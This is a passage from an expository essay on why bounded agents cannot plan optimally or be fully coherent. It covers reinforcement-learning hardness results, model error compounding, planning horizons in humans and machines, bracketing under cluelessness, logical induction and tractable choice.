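$$\mathrm{dist}(w, w^*) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(v - w_1 w^*_1 - w_2 w^*_2 - \dots - w_v w^*_v\bigr).$$

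Putting this into $g$ and multiplying out the power gives a sum. Each term is a feature, which the host can calculate from the present state, multiplied by an unknown weight, which is a product of at most $r$ entries of the right list. There are at most $2v^r$ features, which is two million in the example and polynomial in the number of people. So the optimal value function is linear in known features, as required. Its weights encode the right guest list, much as the lock's value function contained the combination.

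A policy must reach the right list to come within 1/4 of the optimal value, because the reward for running out of steps is far too small to make up the difference. A fast planner would therefore solve 3-SAT if someone could run it on this problem without already knowing the answer. Everything except the reward for running out of steps, including the moves and the features, is easy to simulate from the conditions alone. That reward depends on the unknown list, so Kane and colleagues replace it with zero. A planner that runs for only polynomial time will almost certainly never collect that reward, so it behaves nearly as it would in the original problem, and its chance of failure rises only from 1/10 to 1/8.

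The last step uses a theorem of Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani, who showed in the 1980s that if a randomised algorithm could solve 3-SAT in polynomial time for formulas known to have at most one solution, NP would equal RP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a polynomial-time randomised algorithm never answers "yes" when the answer is "no", and answers "yes" at least half the time when the answer is "yes". Few researchers believe that NP equals RP. If the two classes differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a good policy in every problem of this kind, even when there are only two actions, the moves are deterministic and the optimal value function is linear.

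The agent in this problem may be unable to compute a good policy in any reasonable time, even after gathering enough information to determine one. The agent with the closed simulator, by contrast, lacked enough information.

The problem's difficulty depends on noise in the rewards. If the host received the amount $g(l, w)$ instead of a gamble that paid off with that probability, a single failed attempt would reveal how many people were wrong, and comparing a few such attempts would reveal who they were. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) points out that with fixed rewards, an algorithm can solve the problem in time proportional to the number of features times the horizon.

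Their main result in the 2023 paper was a stronger bound for the noisy case. They redesigned the game as a series of rounds, so that a planner would have to play exponentially many times before the rewards for failure gave it any useful information. They concluded that planning takes time exponential in roughly the fourth root of the number of features or of the horizon, whichever is smaller. A second version, with very many features, gave a bound close to the running time of the best known algorithm, which is exponential in about the square root of the horizon. Both bounds relied on the assumption that even randomised algorithms need exponential time for 3-SAT (the Randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis), which was refuted in the autumn of 2026.

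### Drawing plans at random

A planner could give up looking for the best history and draw one at random instead, making better histories more likely. A common rule gives a history $h$ the probability

$$P(h) = \frac{e^{U(h)/T}}{\sum_{h'} e^{U(h')/T}} ,$$

where $U(h)$ is its outcome utility and $T$, the "temperature", controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. The top of the fraction needs only one history. The bottom is a sum over every history there is, so a planner that calculates it directly has already done the search it was trying to avoid.

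This total is easy to find for the lock, because exactly one sequence scores 1 and the rest score 0. But the planner still can't make the draw. To choose the first digit with the right probability, it needs to know how the total divides among sequences starting with 0, with 1, and so on, and almost any useful information about that would reveal the combination. At a temperature of 1, the right sequence is only 2.7 times as likely as any other, so a draw from $10^{30}$ sequences would almost never open the lock. For half of all draws to open it, the temperature has to be about 0.0145. Anyone who could draw quickly at that temperature could open the lock in two attempts on average. The same method would solve any problem in NP, so fast sampling of this kind is as unlikely as NP being equal to RP.

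Some methods avoid computing the sum by comparing two histories at a time, since the sum cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities. They start with one history, propose a small change, and tend to keep changes that raise the score. This works well on a lock whose score is the number of correct digits. On the original lock, nearly every comparison is between two failures, so the search has no direction.

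Sampling can be easy when the problem has the right structure. For example, with 1,000 states and a reward for each step, the planner can calculate the total by working backwards, summing over actions instead of taking the maximum as the Bellman equation does. This takes about as much computation as planning in the same world.

An agent could also draw candidates from a generator trained on plans that did well in the past, and keep the best. Choosing the best of 10,000 candidates narrows the field by a factor of 10,000, but the lock requires a factor of $10^{30}$, so the generator's training would have to provide the remaining factor of $10^{26}$. It may do so for familiar problems, but a generator trained on past successes won't necessarily favour an untried plan that would score well.

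### How far AIXI is from computable

Hutter remarks that unlimited computing power would make optimal chess and NP-complete problems trivial. An enormous but finite search can solve these. AIXI, his model of an ideal agent in an unknown world, needs more than a finite search because it has to identify which of infinitely many programs fit its history so far. Checking a program requires running it and comparing its output with the history. Some programs run for ever without producing the next piece of output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell these apart from programs that are merely slow.

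A computer can still approximate AIXI by running more and more programs for longer and longer. Its estimated values then converge on the correct ones, which is why Hutter describes AIXI more precisely as "only asymptotically computable". But the computer cannot calculate how close its estimates are at any point, so it cannot determine when it is safe to stop.

AIXItl, the version with limits on time and program length, replaces this endless search with a search over programs of at most $l$ bits. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl admits only programs for which it has found a proof that they never overestimate this reward. At every step, it runs the admitted programs for up to $t$ units of time each and takes the action with the highest estimate. Each step takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ units of time, in addition to the initial search for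 proofs. If $l$ is 100 bits, about the space needed to store a 12-letter word, a computer running a billion programs a second would take about 40 trillion years to choose one action.

### Which conjectures the results need

Several famous questions in complexity theory were settled in the autumn of 2026, so results that rest on conjectures need checking again.

| Result | Conjecture it needs | Position in December 2026 |
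|---|---|---|
| A planner with only a simulator needs exponentially many calls (Kearns and colleagues) | None | Stands |
| Planning from very compact descriptions takes more than polynomial time | None | Stands |
| Planning without a horizon or full observation is undecidable (Madani and colleagues) | None | Stands |
| Planning without observations is intractable (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis) | P ≠ NP | Open |
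| Planning with partial observations is intractable (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis) | P ≠ PSPACE, which is true if P ≠ NP | Open |
| Planning with a linear value function takes more than polynomial time (Kane and colleagues, 2022) | NP ≠ RP | Open |
| The same problem takes exponential time (Kane and colleagues, 2023) | Randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis | Conjecture refuted |

The last row changed when OpenAI and Anthropic announced faster algorithms for 3-SAT, which refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* reports. They also refute the randomised version, since an algorithm that makes no random choices still counts as a randomised one. The 2023 reduction is still valid, so a sufficiently fast planner would still yield a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. But 3-SAT is easier than the hypothesis states, so the exponential bound no longer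 follows. The 2022 paper's much weaker bound, only slightly above polynomial time, relied on the same hypothesis and no longer follows either. That paper's main theorem is unaffected, because the new algorithms don't run in polynomial time.

The remaining conjectures could be settled soon. After the proofs that VP ≠ VNP, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off, according to the Czech news report *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (Root.cz). Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks the question still needs new mathematical methods (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*). A proof of P ≠ NP would make both of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's results in the table unconditional, but not the 2022 theorem, which depends on the formally stronger statement NP ≠ RP.

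### Are the hard cases rare?

Hardness results describe the worst case, and most problems that people face may be much easier. For example, in March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour through 24,978 places in Sweden, a travelling salesman problem in which the number of possible tours has about 99,000 digits. Eurasia Review reports that by June researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than Helsgaun's by more than 69 units out of 855,597, or less than a hundredth of one per cent, and that in May 2004 they proved that his was the shortest. The whole computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer of the time, far less than it would take to check every tour.

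A problem with many possible paths isn't necessarily hard, and some large instances of NP-hard problems can still be solved. In the Swedish example, Helsgaun had the best tour after the first search, in March, but proving that no better tour existed took another fourteen months. A planner who only needed a good route would not have needed that proof.

But the objection needs some reason to expect that an agent's problems will be the easy ones. The usual reason is that real problems have structure. A linear optimal value function is a strong form of structure, yet the 2022 theorem shows that even this doesn't guarantee an easy problem. Kane and colleagues suggest that further conditions might, such as a clear gap in value between the best action and the second best. An agent would then need grounds for thinking that its own world meets those conditions. Sometimes other people choose the problem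 and make it hard on purpose, as when the makers of locks and ciphers try to ensure that nearly every instance is hard.

Problems can also seem easy because someone has already done the computation needed to solve them. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, gives the example of chess programs, which use opening books, tables of solved endgames and trained rules for evaluating positions. A neural network trained on the values that a chess engine's search assigned to moves can play strongly without searching. Sunehag stresses that building an endgame table is a different task from consulting one and requires its own computation. The game-playing program AlphaZero trained for 13 days on 5,000 specialised processors. That much computation may be worthwhile when spread over millions of later games, but an agent facing a new kind of problem has no such stored results to use.

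An agent that has stored values can use them in sparse sampling. Kearns and colleagues note that an initial estimate of the value function can replace the zeros they otherwise put at the bottom of the tree. A shallower tree may then be enough, depending on how large the errors in the estimate are.

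## How far ahead it pays to predict

An agent with unlimited computing power could compare every action path, but its predictions about those paths could still be wrong. Suppose its model of the world predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and one mistake spoils the rest of the prediction. The chance that a ten-step prediction is right throughout is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. For 100 steps it is about 37%, and for 500 steps it is less than 1%. To get all 100 steps right 99% of the time, the agent would need to be about 99.99% accurate at each step.

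These figures can exaggerate the problem, because a mistake matters to the agent only as far as it distorts the estimated value of a plan, and many mistakes don't. For example, a traveller who is wrong about which platform her train will leave from still arrives at the same time.

### From wrong predictions to wrong values

Suppose the agent can earn between 0 and 1 at each of 100 steps and always knows what an action earns in a given situation. But each time it predicts the next situation, it puts 1% of the probability in the wrong place. After the first action 99 steps remain, worth between 0 and 99 in total, so the first misplaced 1% can change the estimated value by at most 0.99. The second can change it by at most 0.98, and so on. With $H$ steps and a misplaced share $\delta$ at each, the errors add up to at most

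$$\delta\,\bigl[(H-1)+(H-2)+\dots+1+0\bigr] = \delta\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

In the example this is 49.5, about half of the total available reward. Doubling the horizon roughly quadruples it. Researchers call this result the *simulation lemma*, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites the quadratic growth as the reason some programs limit rollouts in a learned model to fewer than ten steps.

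If the agent also misjudged every reward by up to 0.01, the error bound would rise by only 1. Direct access to rewards would therefore lower the bound by only 1, to 49.5.

The standard bound is too pessimistic over long horizons. For 300 steps it comes to 448.5, although an estimate of a total between 0 and 300 can't be wrong by more than 300. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the excess to the way the bound adds a fresh 1% at every step, as if none of the probability had gone astray already. They tracked the share that is still in the right place, which is at least $(1-\delta)^t$ after $t$ steps. With exact rewards, the error is then at most

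$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\bigl[1-(1-\delta)^t\bigr] = H-\frac{1-(1-\delta)^H}{\delta},$$

or 36.6 for 100 steps and 205 for 300. No smaller bound can hold in every case. For example, a landlord collects 1 a month from a tenant who will never leave, but her model includes a 1% chance each month that he leaves and the flat stays empty for good. She expects 63.4 over 100 months and receives 100. Since better analysis can't lower the bound any further, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that improvements have to come from the way people train the model.

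When the agent uses its model to choose a plan, the chosen plan can be worth less than the best one by up to twice the largest error in the model's value estimates. The agent may underrate the best plan by that error and overrate the chosen plan by the same amount.

*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) describes the accumulation as linear in the horizon. The apparent contradiction comes from the units. The paper's formula expresses the error relative to the largest total reward the agent could earn, which usually grows with the horizon too. For the lock with 30 dials, where the only reward comes at the end, the error is at most $30\delta$.

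Learned models nevertheless have a reputation for going wrong faster than this. According to Jiang, this is because their errors are often of the wrong kind. Programmers commonly train a model to output a single next situation close to the real one, such as a picture with nearly the right pixels. A picture of a chessboard with one pawn missing is nearly right by that measure, but it shows a different position. He cites earlier work in which models trained on raw pixels easily produced situations that were impossible in the real system.

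An approximate prediction is good enough if similar situations have similar values. A car two centimetres from its predicted position is in about as good a situation as predicted, but a king one square away from its predicted position may be in check. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a bound on how much prediction errors can change the total reward in smooth worlds without chance. Suppose each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, a gap between the predicted and the real situation neither grows nor shrinks by itself, and a gap of one unit changes the reward by at most one. An error of 0.01 in every reward then changes the total by at most 0.1, and an error of 0.01 in every predicted situation changes it by at most 0.9. If gaps can grow by more than about 11% a step, the formula gives no limit.

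### Predicting a few steps, then estimating

The usual remedy is the one in Byrnes's candy example, which is to plan a few steps ahead and rely on stored values after that. An agent that predicts $k$ steps gives a plan the score

$$r_0+\gamma r_1+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}r_{k-1}+\gamma^k\,\hat V(s_k),$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight of each reward relative to the one before and $\hat V(s_k)$ is the learned estimate for the situation reached.

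Two errors enter the score. The learned estimate may be off by up to $\varepsilon$, but it counts only with weight $\gamma^k$, so looking further ahead shrinks this part. The other part comes from the predictions. If the estimates for any two situations differ by at most $D$, the total error is at most

$$E(k)=\gamma^k\varepsilon+\delta\sum_{j=1}^{k}\gamma^j R_{k-j},\qquad R_i=1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{i-1}+\gamma^i D.$$

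Here $R_i$ is the largest difference it can make to be in one situation instead of another when $i$ steps of the lookahead remain. Looking further ahead adds predictions and makes the early ones matter more.

Take $\gamma=0.9$, so the agent can earn at most 10 in total. Let the learned estimate be poor, with $\varepsilon=4$ and $D=2$, and let the model misplace 5% of the probability at each step.

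| Steps predicted | Error from the estimate | Error from the predictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 0.09 | 3.69 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 0.50 | 3.12 |
| 8 | 1.72 | 1.19 | 2.91 |
| 15 | 0.82 | 2.34 | 3.16 |
| 30 | 0.17 | 3.80 | 3.97 |

The bound is lowest at eight steps. The best depth would be three steps if the model misplaced 10% of the probability, and 48 if it misplaced 1%. With a model that misplaces 5%, even one step of prediction would raise the bound if the estimate were accurate to within 0.9.

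In a single choice, the agent loses at most $2E(k)$, assuming it acts perfectly afterwards. If it chooses this way at every step, the losses can add up to $2E(k)/(1-\gamma)$. When the agent predicts eight steps ahead, this bound is 58, which guarantees nothing because the agent can earn at most 10. Worst-case bounds are more useful for showing how the best depth depends on the two errors than for forecasting what an agent will lose.

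Experiments have found a similar pattern. *HaM-World* (2026) tested a program that learns a model of simulated physical tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and replans from a real observation at every step. The test varied the horizon, or how many steps ahead the program planned, and kept the learned model the same. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. Compared with the program's usual six steps, a horizon of 20 improved results on the pole task but lowered them by 8.8% to 85.8% on the other three, and planning took at least three times as long. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested a planner that added a learned long-term estimate to the predicted rewards. In a steering task, a horizon of five did much better than a horizon of one, but horizons of five and nine ended with equal results.

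The best prediction depth can also vary with the situation. A driver can predict further ahead on an empty motorway than at a busy roundabout. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a program that learns how quickly its model's errors build up around each state and predicts less far ahead where they build up faster.

### Ignoring the distant future

An agent with a poor model and no learned estimate can still do better by planning as if the distant future didn't matter. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) generated 1,000 random worlds, each with ten states and two actions. For each world, they drew 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes: 5, 10, 20 and 50 runs of ten random actions. They estimated the world from each dataset, computed the exact best policy for that estimate, and scored the policy in the original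 world.

The real score gave each step's reward 99% of the weight of the step before, an effective horizon of about 100 steps. But the policies that scored best were planned with a much lower weight, on average below about 65%, an effective horizon of less than three steps. The best weight rose as the records grew. Limited computing power doesn't explain these results, because the worlds were small enough to solve exactly.

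Jiang and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting, which means mistaking chance features of the data for a pattern. If only the next reward counts and there are no ties, only one policy can be best, whatever the world's dynamics are. As the horizon grows, more policies could be best, depending on the dynamics, until there are at least 256 of them out of the 1,024 in a world of this size. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one looks best by luck.

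The bound on the loss has two parts. The first is the reward the agent neglects by planning too few steps ahead, which can reach 90 if it plans over ten steps when 100 count. The second comes from the faulty model. It grows at least as fast as the square of the planning horizon and shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Cutting the horizon from 100 steps to ten reduces this second part at least a hundredfold.

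The same thing can happen with a perfect model if the agent samples it too little. In RockSample, a standard planning problem, Jiang and colleagues gave a search program the exact model and allowed it 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 rollouts per decision. A middle depth earned the most reward each time, and the best depth increased with the number of rollouts. With an accurate model and no limit on sampling, a short horizon cannot increase value and may reduce it. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, identifies features of a problem's rewards and dynamics that limit this loss.

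### What accurate predictions guarantee

The bounds so far assume that the model is equally reliable everywhere. A model trained on records is usually most reliable where the records are plentiful, but a planner may choose options that the records barely cover. Suppose a route planner has learned from drivers who took the mountain road only on a few clear nights. Its model predicts that the road is fast, so the planner sends people there in January. The model's predictions could be excellent on average over the roads in the records and still be useless for this decision.

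Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, derives a guarantee that takes this into account. Let $\eta$ measure, in bits, how much worse the model predicts than an ideal predictor over whole courses of events like those in training. Call a branch of the future poorly covered if the agent's policy makes it more than $c$ times as likely as it was in training, and let $p$ be the chance that the agent enters such a branch. If outcomes are worth between 0 and 1, the error in the policy's estimated value is at most

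$$p+\sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2)\,c\,\eta}{2}}.$$

With $\eta=0.001$ and $c=10$, the second term is about 0.06. If the policy has a 30% chance of entering a poorly covered branch, the bound is 0.36, and perfect prediction on the training data would lower it only to 0.30. Suwandi proves that neither term can be dropped. An agent that maximises estimated value also tends to increase $p$, because it favours branches whose value its model overestimates.

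Prediction errors can be even larger in rare worlds. The ideal predictor here is a weighted mixture of possible worlds, like AIXI's, in which a world whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million. If all the error comes from that world, the error there is about a million times the average over the mixture. If the agent's actions were also rare in training, their rarity can multiply the error again.

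Forecasts of what will actually happen, rather than what happens on average, can be valuable even when they are often wrong. Suppose an ice-cream seller can go to the beach, where he earns 10 in sunshine and nothing in rain, or stay in town and earn 6 in either weather. If sun and rain are equally likely, he does best to stay in town without a forecast. A perfect forecast would let him go to the beach only on sunny days and average 8, and one that is right 80% of the time would let him average 7. *Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Transition Predictions* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses this gain for forecasts several steps long. Its agent plans over the forecast period, then adds a value function for everything afterwards that already allows for later forecasts. This avoids treating each possible forecast as part of the situation, which would make the problem far too large to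 solve.

### How far people look ahead

People also cut their planning short, though not always where it would help them most. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had 46 volunteers use two keys to move between six boxes on a screen. Each move won or lost an amount of money shown by symbols on the screen. The volunteers planned sequences of two to eight moves, so they had up to 256 sequences to compare. Some moves lost 140, 100 or 70, depending on the volunteer's group, but could lead to a gain of 140.

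The volunteers had the information to value every sequence, but they tended to stop evaluating a sequence as soon as it reached one of these large losses, which left some of the best ones unexamined. This pruning did not hurt the first group's results, because an equally good sequence always avoided the loss. It hurt the results of the group with losses of 70 the most, yet they pruned just as readily. A statistical model in which people examined every sequence to the end predicted 77% of the volunteers' moves. A model that included pruning and an attraction to boxes that had brought large gains before predicted 91%. The volunteers also weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but this did not explain the pruning. They could accept a large loss in a three-move problem and then avoid it when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem.

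People seem to plan further ahead with practice. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. They inferred how far ahead people planned by fitting a search program to their moves, and the program's predictions also matched response times and eye movements to some extent. Over five sessions, thirty people improved by about 90 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. The analysis attributed 36 points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features of the board. The thirty players did not get better at judging positions, but 1,000 users of a mobile version, who started out worse at it, did.

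When the researchers gave 30 other players 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, those with more time planned further ahead but played no better. Judging by the fitted program, they also overlooked more features, which cancelled the benefit.

Beginners appear to look hardly ahead at all. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 238 people to judge who would win each of 121 unfamiliar board games before playing any of them. A program that simulated about six complete games, looking one move ahead at each turn, explained 81% of the variation in people's average judgements, about as much as anything could given the noise in the answers. A program that searched about five moves deep with a more expert scoring rule explained 65%, and random play explained 47%. The shallow program was about 700 times faster than the deep one, and its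 estimates still correlated well with the results of perfect play.

The chess network in Sunehag's example is at the other extreme. It needs no lookahead because its estimates already reflect an engine's search. The example shows how far a good estimate can replace search. It does not show that search in chess is unreliable, because the rules make the result of every move certain.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

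All these calculations assume that the agent can list the situations that might follow. It can't assign even a low probability to a situation it has never conceived of. Savage confined his theory to "small worlds", limited problems that leave out some possibilities on purpose. His cook treats "six-egg omelette" as a final consequence, though the omelette might make a guest ill, and the illness could have further consequences. Giving the omelette a single value is like stopping a rollout and using a learned estimate, which works if the estimate is good.

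An agent that knows its list of possibilities is incomplete can add a "catchall", an entry for everything it hasn't thought of. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, point out that the agent has no principled way to decide how probable the catchall is. More data doesn't obviously help, because past surprises were about other things.

This is a serious problem for consequentialists, who hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences, including those in the distant future. If they can't tell which act that is, philosophers call them *clueless*. Kollin and colleagues discuss the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's example of a donor choosing between a charity that protects children from malaria and one that grants wishes to sick children. Saving lives may increase the population, which could speed up economic growth or exhaust natural resources.

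In their version, the malaria charity gives one child a benefit of 10 and the wish-granting charity gives a different child a benefit of 1. Future generations lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The donor puts the chance of running out at 30% if she funds wishes, but can only put it between 30% and 80% if she funds malaria nets. The expected value of funding wishes is then 1 − 30 + 35 = 6, while that of funding nets is anywhere from 15 down to −60, depending on the probability she uses. She can't say that either is better, or that they are equally good.

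Kollin and colleagues propose *bracketing*, which means setting aside the effects one can't assess and deciding based on the rest. The donor sets aside future generations, compares 10 with 1, and funds the nets. This differs from shortening the horizon, because the effects one can't assess are not always the most distant. Kollin and colleagues still expect bracketing to favour near-term causes in practice.

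The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill doubt that reasonable uncertainty is wide enough to undermine the case for trying to improve the far future. Kollin and colleagues answer that even well-meant efforts can backfire. For example, cutting nuclear weapons can weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely.

The simplest form of bracketing considers each person separately, and it can pick an option that is much worse overall. Suppose one option gives Ann 1 unit of value and gives 10 to either Ben or Carol, depending on an event whose probability is completely unknown. Another gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of the two would get nothing under the first option. Nobody can say which option is better for Ben or for Carol, so this method ignores them and picks the first option because it is better for Ann. But the second option produces a total of 20 instead of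 11 whatever happens. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer to look for the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. Here that group is all three people, and the second option is better for them as a group.

The philosopher Brian Hedden objects to the reasoning behind such rules. He argues that if nobody can say which option is better for Ben, the reasons concerning Ben don't cancel out, so a small benefit to Ann needn't decide the choice. Kollin and colleagues reply that his objection assumes the view of reasons they reject. The disagreement matters for the donor because the effects she sets aside could be many times larger than the difference of 9 on which she decides.

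### Choosing in circles

Even the improved version can rank options in a circle. Suppose nobody can put any probability on whether a dam will hold.

| Option | Ann | Ben, if the dam holds | Ben, if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Between A and B, the better option for Ben depends on the dam, so bracketing leaves only Ann, and A beats B. B beats C for the same reason. But C has a higher total than A whether or not the dam holds, so C beats A.

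Someone who follows these rankings may give up value for nothing. Suppose she has A, and a trader offers to exchange it for A−, which is slightly worse for everyone. If she refuses, he will offer B, and if she refuses that, C. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take C over A. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So her first choice is between A− and B. She accepts A− because it is still better than B for Ann, although she could have kept A by refusing every offer.

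Kollin and colleagues respond by applying bracketing to whole plans. The agent first discards any plan that is clearly worse, counting everyone's interests, than another plan she could carry out. This rules out A− and A, since C is better than both. She then uses bracketing to choose between B and C, and takes B. The trader can no longer exploit her, but she has to accept B even though bracketing ranks A− above it in a direct comparison. Kollin and colleagues are not confident that this is the best version of the rule, partly because it may fail to recommend gathering information that would make more effects assessable. The rule also requires the agent to survey her plans in advance and know which she would carry out, and bounded agents have trouble predicting their own later choices.

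## Why a limited agent cannot be fully coherent

Someone who ranks three options in a circle may accept a trade that leaves her worse off than when she began, as in the example of the dam. A *coherent* agent could never make this mistake, because its beliefs, preferences and choices would all fit a single probability function and a single utility function. Decision theory assumes that an ideal agent is coherent. A limited agent falls short partly because checking beliefs for consistency and finding the choices that maximise utility are both hard problems. What it should do now also depends on how well it will think and act later.

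### Believing everything that follows

Probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. A coherent agent that accepts the rules of multiplication must therefore be certain immediately that 181 divides 82,717, and equally certain of every other consequence of its beliefs. Philosophers call this requirement *logical omniscience*. A person with ten seconds to think might put the probability that 181 is a factor at 1%, and sell a ticket for 5p that pays £1 if it is. She is then bound to lose 95p to any buyer who has done the division, even though she made no mistake and only lacked the time to do it herself.

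Savage's theory has the same requirement in another form. It starts from a list of possible states of the world, exactly one of which is true. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018) point out in *Uncertainty and computational complexity* that making sure no two states on a long list overlap can take a lot of logical reasoning.

Even an agent with a consistent set of probabilities may be unable to work out what they imply. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating probabilities exactly is NP-hard in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that show how the probability of each variable depends on a few others. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating those probabilities is also NP-hard.

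The party host from the planning example shows why. She has 100 possible guests and a list of conditions to meet. Suppose she tosses a fair coin to decide whether to invite each guest. The probability that the resulting list meets every condition is above zero only if some valid list exists, so computing it exactly would solve 3-SAT. She can easily estimate it to within 0.01 by repeating the tosses many times and counting how often the list meets every condition.

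But suppose the host asks a program how probable it is that Ann is on the list, *given* that the list meets every condition, and the program's answer is always within 0.49 of the true probability. She invites Ann if the answer is above 0.5 and leaves her off otherwise. If every valid list includes Ann, the answer is at least 0.51, and if none does, it is at most 0.49. If only some do, a valid list is still possible whichever she decides. She then asks about Bob, given her decision about Ann, and so on. After 100 questions she has a valid list, if there is one. So unless P equals NP, no fast program can give even such rough answers in every case.

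Inference is much easier in some networks, such as those with at most one path between any two variables. Bossaerts and colleagues also note that Savage's axioms guarantee that an agent's choices stay consistent as evidence arrives, but not that it learns quickly. They suggest that an organism whose survival depends on adapting fast should probably put fast learning ahead of coherence.

### Coherence in the long run

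In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard of belief for agents without logical omniscience. They imagine a market where a program posts a daily price between 0 and 1 for a ticket that pays 1 if a given mathematical statement is true. The price serves as the statement's probability. The traders are programs that must decide what to buy and sell in polynomial time. The pricing program is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

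Garrabrant and colleagues constructed a program that meets this standard and proved that the standard implies many other properties. The program's prices converge to coherent values. It also learns patterns before it has proofs. If a fast program can list a series of provable statements, the price of the $n$th statement on day $n$ approaches 1, even when finding its proof would take far longer than $n$ days. If no fast method can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10%.

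These guarantees apply in the limit, not on any particular day. The program would still count as a logical inductor if someone replaced its first million days of prices with nonsense. In general, there is no way to calculate when a price is close to its final value. The program is also far too slow to use, and its guarantees don't help a person who has ten seconds to factorise 82,717.

### Many choices and one utility function

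Savage's axioms also require an agent to rank every pair of options. Ten goods can form 1,024 different bundles, 40 goods can form more than a trillion, and Bossaerts and colleagues note that a typical American supermarket stocks over 40,000 items. No shopper could store a ranking of all the possible bundles. If she has a formula for the value of a bundle, she can compare any two when she needs to, but she will still have difficulty finding the best one.

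*Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) studies agents who make many choices at once, such as an investor with dozens of assets. For each choice, the agent picks one gamble from a short list, and she cares about the combined result. With 100 choices and two gambles for each, there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ combinations.

Camara calls the agent's choices *rational* if they maximise the expected value of some continuous utility function in every menu she could face. This need not be the function she really cares about. Her choices are *tractable* if an algorithm could produce them in polynomial time, and *symmetric* if it makes no difference to her which item a given amount comes from. If P ≠ NP, choices with all three properties must come from a utility function that is a sum of separate parts:

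$$u(x_1, \dots, x_n) = f(x_1) + f(x_2) + \dots + f(x_n).$$

An agent with this function can decide about each item without considering the others. Economists call this *narrow choice bracketing*, and experiments have found that people often do it. The theorem gives a reason to expect this behaviour, but its condition is very restrictive. An investor who cares only about her total income meets the condition only if she is indifferent to risk, valuing an even chance of £100 as much as £50. If she dislikes risk, no polynomial-time method can maximise her expected utility in every menu.

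One of Camara's examples shows why interactions between items make choosing so difficult. A person can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils, and a single coin toss determines what arrives. She chooses whether an apple is delivered on heads or on tails, and makes the same choice for a pear. She is sure to eat if she picks heads for one and tails for the other, but has only an even chance if she picks heads for both. Yet if she considers each fruit separately, she has no reason to prefer heads or tails.

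Suppose a random draw from the host's list of conditions replaces the coin, and each condition now involves two guests, such as "Ann comes or Bob stays away". For each guest, the host chooses "comes" or "stays away", and each choice that satisfies the drawn condition earns a piece of fruit. Only one piece is useful to her, so her expected utility is the share of conditions that her guest list meets. Maximising that share is NP-hard. She can easily calculate the expected utility of any one guest list, so the difficulty lies entirely in finding the best one. Camara proved that a similar translation exists for every symmetric utility function that isn't a sum of separate parts.

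Some interactions are manageable even when items aren't interchangeable. A person's need for sunscreen and for a winter coat both depend on where she lives, so she can plan each purchase separately for each possible town and then choose the town. Camara proved that this approach, *dynamic choice bracketing*, is fast if the interactions are sparse enough. He also argued that rational and tractable choices must take this form, but he assumed that 3-SAT needs exponential time even for a program that receives a short hint for each problem size. The faster 3-SAT algorithms of autumn 2026 need no hint, so they refute that assumption too, and his argument that such sparse interactions are *necessary* no longer holds as he stated it. The theorem about symmetric choices assumes only P ≠ NP, so it is unaffected.

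### Doing better by being inconsistent

An agent with an intractable objective could give up on maximising it and settle for a guaranteed share of the best expected payoff. Camara proved that for many objectives, the agent can have any two of the following but not all three: tractable choices, consistent choices (ones that fit some utility function), and a guaranteed share of the best expected payoff. He calls this the *choice trilemma*.

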